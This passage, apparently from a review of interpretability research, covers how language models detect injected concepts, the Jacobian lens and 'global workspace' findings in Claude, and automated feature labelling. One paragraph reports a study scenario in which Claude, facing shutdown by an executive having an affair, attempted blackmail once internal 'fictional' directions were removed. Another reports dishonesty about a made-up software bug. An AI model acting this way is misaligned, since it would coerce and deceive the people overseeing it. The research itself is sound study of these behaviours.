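Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported detecting a concept on about 39% of these trials and on none of the trials without an injection. The detection rate ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

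Using transcoder features, like those in the Haiku study, they found two groups that matter. *Gate* features raise the score of "No" against "Yes". They are most active when there is no injection, and many of them are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer. *Evidence carriers* are mostly in the layers right after the injection. Their activation rises with the strength of the injection, and their output lowers the gates. Roughly:

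input to a gate = its usual input − sum over carriers of (activation × strength of inhibition)

A similar sum turns off Haiku's default refusal. In Gemma, one carrier can respond to a vector and another to its opposite. The gate's activation then falls whether the model's activations move along the vector or against it, so its graph against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. The hand-written network that compared pairs of objects computed |a − b| in the same way, from two one-sided results.

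The strongest gate in Gemma does show this upside-down V. The researchers tested the gates by exchanging their activations between runs:

| Change | Trials on which the model claimed a detection |
|---|---|
| Injection, with the gates reset to their values without one | fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| No injection, with the gates set to their values from an injected run | rose to at most 25.1% |
| The same two changes to the features that most promote "Yes" | almost no effect |

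The model reports an injection mainly because "No" gets weaker, not because something pushes it towards "Yes". When the researchers made Gemma name a concept whether or not it had reported an injection, resetting the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So noticing and naming seem to depend on largely different parts of the model, as Lindsey's distinction suggests.

The evidence for the carriers is less direct. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the top-ranked ones barely changed how often the model claimed to detect a concept. But removing all the carriers found for the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activation. This shows that the carriers suppress the gate, although no small group of them accounts for the effect.

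### Where the ability comes from

The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and on about 40% of trials with one, so its answers carried no information about whether there was an injection. The later training that turned it into an assistant cut the rate of false reports to 0%. The upside-down V is also much weaker in the base model.

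To find the stage at which the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested public snapshots of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. After its basic training, this model first learned to imitate example answers. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It began to tell injected trials from others only after DPO. The researchers also ran their own short training on the version from before DPO:

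| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official, after imitation | −11.5 |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Retrained with DPO | +14.4 |
| Retrained with DPO, preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Retrained with DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Retrained to imitate the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The effect seems to depend on learning from comparisons between answers. The topic of the answers mattered little, because removing any one topic from the training data left the effect in place. It is still unclear how such comparisons produce the gates, since none of this training involved injections. Macar and colleagues also found that training models to refuse requests seems to suppress some true reports of injections.

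### A lean towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer 97% of the time. But the same injections had almost the same effect on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

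Claude doesn't seem to have this problem. Lindsey ran the same kind of control, and the injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

Macar and colleagues considered a subtler version of the objection, in which only some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". They divided their 500 concepts into those that Gemma detected fairly often and those it seldom detected, then found the direction between the two groups' average vectors. If only this direction mattered, replacing a well-detected concept's component along it with that of a poorly detected concept should make the detections disappear. This swap lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, but keeping that component and exchanging everything else lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

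They also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. Only one of these could push the model along a single "yes" direction. Yet the model reported a detection in both cases for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts. A lean towards "yes" may still contribute to Gemma's reports, but it can't fully explain them.

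Asking the model where the injection was also gets around the objection, because a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't favour one place over another. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama picked the right one up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected in later layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the disturbance fades from layer to layer, and that a late injection leaves too little computation for the model to turn it into an answer.

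### Ten positions and two groups of heads

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues combined the two kinds of question in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt lists ten words with labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. They inject a concept at one of the words or inject nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so unlike Lindsey or Macar and colleagues, they don't need another language model to judge free-form replies.

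| Model | Correct position after an injection (chance: 10%) | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six styles of label, and the results for positions range from 27% to 84% depending on the style. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so the averages don't show how the models would do on a word chosen at random.

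The researchers found two groups of attention heads in each model. The first is a set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers, which a search selected for their joint effect on whether the model names a position at all. When the researchers gave these heads the outputs they have without an injection, the share of "none" answers on injected trials rose from 24–38% to 61–82%. The second group is one or two *router heads* in a later layer. After an injection, they attend more to the token right after the affected word. When the researchers made them attend to the token after a different word instead, the models named that other word in 63%, 70% and 36% of cases.

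To separate the two roles, the researchers started with a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, such as 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another, such as 7. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. In a separate test, the researchers reset the gate heads but left the router heads with information about an injection, and the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials. The gate heads therefore mainly affect whether a model reports a position, and the router heads mainly affect which position it reports.

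Zou and colleagues partly explain how the gate heads respond. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so when the key changes, the effect on the score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If the query has length 1 and the key changes by a vector of length 5, the score changes by 5 when that vector is parallel to the query and by 0 when it is at right angles to it. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as concepts they located badly, but the part of that change along the query was 1.2 to 1.8 times as large. This describes part of the noticing as multiplication, but it doesn't explain why the queries point where they do.

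Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered, while Zou and colleagues explain the behaviour with heads. This may be because the tasks differ. Zou and colleagues disturb one earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the position of the answer. In Lindsey's design, the injection also covers the last tokens before the answer, where an MLP can respond to it directly. Macar and colleagues say that the role of attention in their circuit is still unclear, and Zou and colleagues haven't yet studied the MLPs in theirs.

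### Whether any oddity would do

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models sometimes report injections correctly, but doubt that the reports are about injections. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct report doesn't show which one the model is responding to.

They added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections too. They then let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose manipulated activations, while Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found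 their circuit, also reproduced most of the basic result but failed this harder test.

Zou and colleagues reply that their models don't respond to just any disturbance. When they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models named the right position at most 7% of the time, and they named any position about as often as they did without an injection. Putting the concept's name in the list without an injection didn't lead the models to name the right position either. Similarly, Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when the vectors were larger.

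This is a good argument against a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, but a weaker one against Singh and colleagues. They used meaningful concepts in the prompt, and a mechanism that responds to some directions and not others can still fail to distinguish an injected concept from one that the prompt activated. The comparison with random vectors is also somewhat unfair, because Zou and colleagues picked the concepts that worked best but did not select among the random vectors.

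Models can also learn to be selective in this way. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injections, and the best one detected 95.5% of concepts unseen in training. The models detected vectors close in direction to the training vectors but almost never detected vectors far from them. The training data included random vectors as examples to reject, so part of this selectivity is expected. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects of different injected concepts gradually rotated towards a shared direction over the later layers, and no small group of heads was necessary. This mechanism differs from the gates and carriers, which shows that models can correctly report an injection in more than one way.

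### A trace that untrained networks also carry

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to locate an injection. They disturbed one of nine sentences in prompts to OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the answer position. They compared the probe with the model's answers at different stages of the model's training.

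| Stage | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did much better on a network with random weights than the 11.3% it reached on shuffled labels, even though such a network can't have learned to monitor itself. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so a large disturbance leaves a trace at later positions whatever the weights are. A model that learns to use this trace can locate the disturbance without any wider access to its own computation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the probe doesn't show that the model uses the same trace. The result also depends on the setting, since the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

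Half of the injected vectors in these tests were random. Even if the released model had located every concept vector, it would have had to locate at least 79% of the random ones to reach 89.6% overall. Random vectors failed in the experiments of Zou and colleagues, but those models could answer "none", whereas OLMo had to choose a sentence. A random vector may leave enough of a trace for a model to locate it without affecting whatever makes the model report an injection. This is only a guess, because the models and the injections also differed, but it fits the division between gates and routers.

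It would also explain why the base version of OLMo 3 can locate a disturbance, while OLMo 3.1 couldn't give a reliable yes-or-no answer until after DPO. The later training may add little information about the disturbance and mainly connect the information already in the model to its answer.

### Whether anomaly detection counts as introspection

Part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues, who adopt Lindsey's criteria, think an anomaly detector can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it, provided that the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. They argue that the gate-head result meets the second condition, because information about the position was often not enough to produce a report.

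Singh and colleagues want more. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and it would be a causal link from the state to the report, but it would no more represent the state *as* a state of the model than a strip of metal that bends in the heat represents the temperature. They suggest three kinds of evidence that a feature does represent such a thing:

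- It responds to other relevant abnormalities, not only to the kind that researchers happened to test.
- Later parts of the model use it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to express less confidence.
- It can be told apart from its cue, so that a supposed detector of injections stays quiet when a vector is long for some other reason.

The existing results on the second point are mixed. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model normally denied having meant to say it. When Lindsey injected the matching concept before that word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it. An earlier internal state therefore affected the model's judgement about its own output, but injection worked best at a different layer than in the earlier experiment, which suggests a different mechanism.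 By contrast, detecting injections did not protect the models of Fonseca Rivera and Africa. Steering them towards wrong answers worked 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before their training.

The threshold rule is an ideal case for the question of homunculus errors, because it leaves no detector to explain. Every successful explanation will end in ordinary circuits, just as an explanation of arithmetic ends in parts that can't add. Singh and colleagues write that an ordinary circuit gives no reason to credit a model with anything specially introspective, but introspection in their stronger sense, if a model has it, must lie in how such circuits are organised and used. Their three kinds of evidence are about that organisation and use.

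### How much of "notices" has an explanation

Macar and colleagues explain much of what "notices" means in terms of a mechanism. When a model "notices" an injection, many features become more active, their outputs reduce the activity of features that support "No", and "Yes" gets the higher score. Each step is a weighted sum followed by a simple function. No step involves a part that is aware of the injection, so the account passes the test of explaining an ability by simpler ones.

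It is weaker on why the carriers respond. Some cases are easy to explain. For example, one carrier for the concept "granite" is a feature for geological terms, and an injected "granite" vector presumably activates it because the two directions overlap. But text about granite should activate it too, and if that also lowered the gates, the model would report an injected thought whenever the text mentioned granite. To detect something unusual, the model has to take into account what would be usual given the text, and the sum above has no term for this.

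Perhaps other features supply the missing comparison, such as the carriers active on interjections and abrupt transitions in informal text. Or perhaps there isn't much of a comparison, which would fit the finding that models wrongly report an injection when the prompt contains an obsession. Researchers could test this by measuring the gates in Gemma when the prompt mentions granite and no vector is injected.

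The circuit also leaves much of the variation between concepts unexplained. The strongest gate is less suppressed for concepts that Gemma seldom detects, but its activation correlates with the detection rate at only −0.23. The researchers chose the carriers partly for activation that rises with injection strength, so this rise is not a separate finding.

The name "gate" causes little trouble, since nobody thinks a gate is aware and the formula defines what it does. The main risk is confusing the gates in different studies. The gate features in Gemma 3 27B promote the answer "No" until an injection lowers their activations, while replacing the outputs of Zou and colleagues' gate heads with those from an injected run produces more reports.

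"Evidence" is a riskier word. Someone normally weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion, and Macar and colleagues do write of gates that combine the evidence into a "detection decision". The weighing here is only addition, so it involves no homunculus. But the word also implies that the carriers' activity indicates an injection, and an active geology feature indicates one only if nothing in the text is about geology. "Gate-lowering features" would describe every effect the researchers measured without implying that the model has compared the active features with the text.

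## Self-monitoring: the reported global workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that Claude can put the contents of a small set of representations into words, change them on request, and use the same set in reasoning that it never writes down. This is a much broader claim about what Claude can report than the one about injected concepts. The researchers also found words such as "BUT" and "damn" among these contents, and read them as evidence that the model monitors its own behaviour.

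The name comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they all share. Although the theory is about consciousness, we can assess the experiments only as evidence about how a language model computes its answers.

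### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates an activation into a list of words by estimating which words a small change to the activation would make the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose moving an activation by 0.1 in some direction raises a later logit for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. A direction with a high average slope for "spider" tends to make the model output "spider", whatever the text.

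For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a matrix of average slopes:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction stands for a Jacobian, a matrix with the slope of every entry of the final vector with respect to every entry of the earlier one. The average runs over pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the product as if it were a final vector:

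readout = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h(ℓ, t)))

W is the model's last matrix, which produces the logits, and "norm" is the rescaling step. The readout scores every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers look at the highest-scoring ones.

The results on causal abstraction showed that a map that is too flexible can perform computation that is then credited to the model. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this because it is linear and is computed from the model's own derivatives. An older method, the tuned lens, illustrates the problem. It is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens already gives "red" at layers where the Jacobian lens gives "Mars".

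Each token has its own direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The part of an activation in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space's contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

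### Swapping a spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the readout contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6".

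On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it computes the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some "8".

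The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They averaged activations over prompts that implied a concept such as China, which gave them a vector for the concept without using the lens. Then they split this vector in two and swapped each part separately.

| Part of the concept vector swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
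|---|---|
| J-space part (roughly 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

Most of the vector thus lies outside the J-space, but most of its effect on the answer goes through it.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout at the start of the next line contained "fight", and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers used the same method to swap "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending, as it had when researchers changed the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show that the model stores its plan at the line break.

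One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words don't match the representations it uses.

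The model can also put concepts into the J-space on request. The researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the readout. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

### What survives without the J-space

To see what the J-space is needed for, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to produce, so the test would target its reasoning rather than its output.

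| Little affected, even by the heaviest removal | Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice questions | two-step questions (almost none right) |
| judging whether a text is positive or negative | summaries and translations |
| finding an answer in a passage | trivia questions without answer options |
| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

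The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

The same information can be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another. Given a passage in Spanish, the model normally named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French", it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

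Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that survive as "automatic" and tasks that suffer as "flexible" or "deliberate". These are useful labels, but they explain little so far. The researchers suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. Saying that a task survives because it is automatic would then be circular. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

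### Finding variables and finding algorithms

Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In his response, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind distinguishes variable interpretability, which finds what a model stores during a computation, from algorithm interpretability, which finds how the model computes what it stores. He places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group.

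In the spider example, "spider" is a variable, and the swap shows that later parts of the model use it. We don't learn how the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to "8". The swap is still progress by the standard of discharge, because it divides a two-step question into two simpler acts of recall. But the claim that Claude "works out that the animal is a spider" describes a process, and the lens shows only its result.

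Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and tried to reproduce the findings with two junior researchers on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results were mixed:

- Swapping concepts changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Swaps worked on prompts in several languages, where the lens also found the expected concepts.
- On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors.
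- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda says that this could be due to the team's own errors or to a less capable model.

The team also found that single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are part of Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. One prompt was the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen usually explained the pun, but sometimes praised the nutritional value of eggs instead when the team steered against these tokens.

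Nanda suggests that the model had concluded that the sentence was ambiguous and run a subroutine to resolve it, which would make this a case of algorithm interpretability. That seems too generous, because finding a variable that selects a procedure, like the one that made the imaginary adder round its sums, doesn't explain the procedure. The evidence is also preliminary. The team chose the prompts by hand, and removing the tokens, as opposed to steering against them, had little effect.

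### A stage without a viewer

People could easily imagine the workspace as another Cartesian theatre, in which some other part of Claude watches the J-space and that viewer's own abilities remain unexplained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, encourages this picture by saying that an active pattern means Claude has a word "on its mind".

Dennett's alternative was "fame in the brain". A person is famous because many people know about them, and no official has to certify it. Similarly, a representation becomes globally available by affecting many processes, without any single process viewing it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of workspace theory, apply this idea to the J-space in their commentary.

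The experiments identify parts of the proposed mechanism. In the middle layers, an MLP's response to a J-lens vector is up to about ten times as large as its response to a random direction. Certain attention heads also copy J-lens vectors from one position to another more strongly and accurately than other directions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's reports of injected concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%, while its next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions. None of these components has to understand what it copies. When "China" replaces "France", one set of weights can produce "Beijing" and another "Chinese" without an inner viewer interpreting the concept for them.

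Shared directions seem to remove the need for a viewer, but they don't explain what determines which content enters the J-space. For example, the number of characters in a line is absent from the readout while the model continues the text, but appears when someone asks for it. Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't identified the mechanism behind this selection. Explaining it by saying that Claude "chooses what to think about" replaces the viewer with another homunculus, one that selects what enters the J-space.

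It is also uncertain whether there is a single workspace at all. In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream has the structure that workspace theory describes, including separate modules that all receive its contents.

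They think the evidence for the first claim is strong and the evidence for the second suggestive. They point out that the lens selects vectors with large effects on later output, so it isn't surprising that these vectors have unusually wide influence. Perhaps many independent mechanisms each use a few of them. In that case, "the workspace" would just be a name for a list of vectors, and it would be misleading to say that it does anything.

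Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic but note two important differences from the brain. One is ignition, the jump in brain activity from a weak, local response to a strong, widespread one when a stimulus becomes conscious. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as partial evidence of ignition, but they still don't know whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

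The other difference is recurrence. In the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, which keeps a thought active. A transformer processes each token in one direction only, so Tait concludes in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that it contains no workspace of any kind. That seems too strong, because later layers can use what earlier layers wrote, and later tokens can use what the model computed at earlier ones. But the one-way design limits self-monitoring. If a late layer registers a problem, it can affect only the layers and tokens that follow, not what earlier layers have already done at that token.

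### Whether the claim could fail

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. He argues that the lens finds whatever the model is disposed to say, so it is unsurprising that the J-space is reportable. If being conscious just means being available for report, a measure of consciousness based on reports will always match the reports, and no experiment could prove the theory wrong. Hoel also offers a more mundane description of the J-space, as a fairly constant transformation that gradually turns internal processing into output.

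This is a serious objection to using the J-space as a test for consciousness. It has less force against the claims about computation, several of which could easily have failed. The Spanish passage might have continued in French after the swap, or the spider's leg count might have stayed at eight. A model can also use information without having it ready to report, since this one uses the length of a line to decide where to break it even when that length isn't in the J-space. This counts against Hoel's view that reasoning comes with reportability almost automatically.

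Hoel's other argument is about the layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors fall into three sharply separated blocks of layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call sensory, workspace and motor. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that found no sharp blocks, and notes that Gurnee and colleagues call their boundary between workspace and motor layers "somewhat post-hoc". Nanda's team found similar but less clean blocks in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet has one. These differences between models are a good reason not to generalise from Sonnet's layers to language models as a whole, but they don't undermine the swaps, which don't depend on where the blocks begin and end. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* now offers ready-made lenses for several open models, so more tests should be possible.

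### "BUT", "damn" and "fictional"

The evidence for self-monitoring comes from comparing Sonnet 4.5 with its base version. The training that turns the base model into the assistant changes what the J-space contains. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain has gone, the assistant's readout at that point includes "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's includes words such as "pain" and "now".

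Gurnee and colleagues then looked for reactions to the assistant's own behaviour. When the model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn. They didn't appear when it answered as Claude, or in the base model.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" was prominent in the readout. It was much weaker when the prefill was the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that was obviously wrong for some other person.

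The model's behaviour didn't reflect this signal. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After factual errors and wrong choices for other people, it corrected itself or stopped nearly every time. So "BUT" was strongest where the model didn't object, rather than where it did. Gurnee and colleagues call this signal "an internal objection that the model does not voice".

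The word "damn" comes from a third experiment, in which the model copied a sentence after being told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept still appeared in the readout. In the assistant, a word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Anthropic tells general readers that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails".

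### Readable, effective, or monitoring

"Claude notices its own lapse" combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a word is readable, meaning it ranks high in the lens. Comparisons with the base model support this well for "BUT" and "damn", and make it unlikely that the words merely echo the text. But the lens always returns words, because each of its directions corresponds to a token. The "damn" direction makes the model more likely to say "damn" in an average text, and concluding that it represents annoyance at a failure requires a further inference.

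A stronger claim is that the direction has effects, and there is evidence of this for other words in the J-space. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its readout contained "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda cautions that the removal may partly work by stopping the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would change what it does next.

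Another experiment avoids some of this difficulty. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to answer questions that interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, then tested it without them. On a test of whether it would admit that an earlier part of the task contained a made-up software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged. This is good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but it doesn't show that anything in the model reflects on its principles during the task.

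In the experiments reported in the main text, the researchers read "BUT" and "damn" but didn't remove them or swap them for other words, so the directions for these words may have no effect on what the model does next.

The strongest claim is that something in the model monitors its behaviour. This doesn't require a homunculus, since even a thermostat monitors a room. But a monitor has to respond differently to success and failure, and the experiment with "damn" can't show that difference because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial. "Damn" might be a response to the instruction alone. People who write about trying not to think of something usually describe failing, so a model trained on their writing might associate the instruction with words for failure. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two possibilities and call their interpretation tentative.

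Dehaene and Naccache had asked for tests of whether the J-space registers errors, and they describe "damn" as emerging after the model fails to follow the instruction. That description already assumes that "damn" is a response to the error. A better test would use milder wording, such as telling the model to "ignore" a concept, which kept the concept out of the readout in many but not all trials of an earlier experiment. Researchers could compare "damn" in the successful and unsuccessful trials, then remove it to see whether the forbidden concept becomes more common later in the sentence.

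"BUT" comes closer to monitoring, since it depends on whether the reply matches the model's earlier choice. The control with the preferred option is also evidence against the simple alternative that the model is about to concede something to the other side. But nobody has traced the mechanism that compares the reply with the preference, or shown that the model uses the result. Calling "BUT" an "objection" therefore assumes a comparison that researchers have yet to find, and suggests a purpose for which the model's behaviour gives no evidence.

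A less striking experiment, inspired by Dehaene and Naccache's comments, provides better evidence of self-control. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it mistakenly named France about five times as often.

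The model could avoid saying "France" through a mechanism much simpler than watching for the word and stopping itself, and that mechanism could need the same information. In GPT-2, the copy-suppressing head 10.7 acts only when its query matches a word that earlier layers have predicted. If something similar happens in Claude, removing "France" early would leave the suppressing components with nothing to match, and the model would say the name. To test this, researchers would have to find those components and work out what they compute.

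## Feature descriptions written by language models

The researchers who found "BUT" and "damn" in Claude's activations interpreted those words themselves. For most features, a language model writes the interpretation. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, which *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls infeasible to inspect by hand.

### From coffee texts to a label and a score

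In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Other researchers have since adapted their method to features. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts, and keep passages where the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model, the *explainer*, what these passages have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
3. Give the label and some texts to another language model, the *simulator*, which predicts the feature's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

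One of the features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* comes from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and an explainer labelled it "mentions of coffee and related terms". Suppose its activations on "his creamy cappuccino foam" are 0, 0, 6 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8 and 0 (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token). With a for actual and p for predicted activations:

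score = sum of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √(sum of (a − mean a)² × sum of (p − mean p)²)

Both means are 2, so the score is 32 / √(24 × 48), or about 0.94. A perfect prediction would score 1.

This score depends only on when the feature is active, so the study also tested how the feature affects the output. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but strengthening the feature made it write about coffee. Suppressing the feature changed Llama's description of a breakfast product from Brazil from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Here the label fits both the texts that activate the feature and its effect on the output.

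Other scores replace the predicted activations with simpler judgements. In *detection*, a language model decides whether a passage contains what the label describes. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether marked tokens are examples of what the label describes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts passages into groups by how active the feature is. A Gemini model writes a label of at most 20 words, then uses it to guess which group each of 50 documents came from.

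### What a high score can hide

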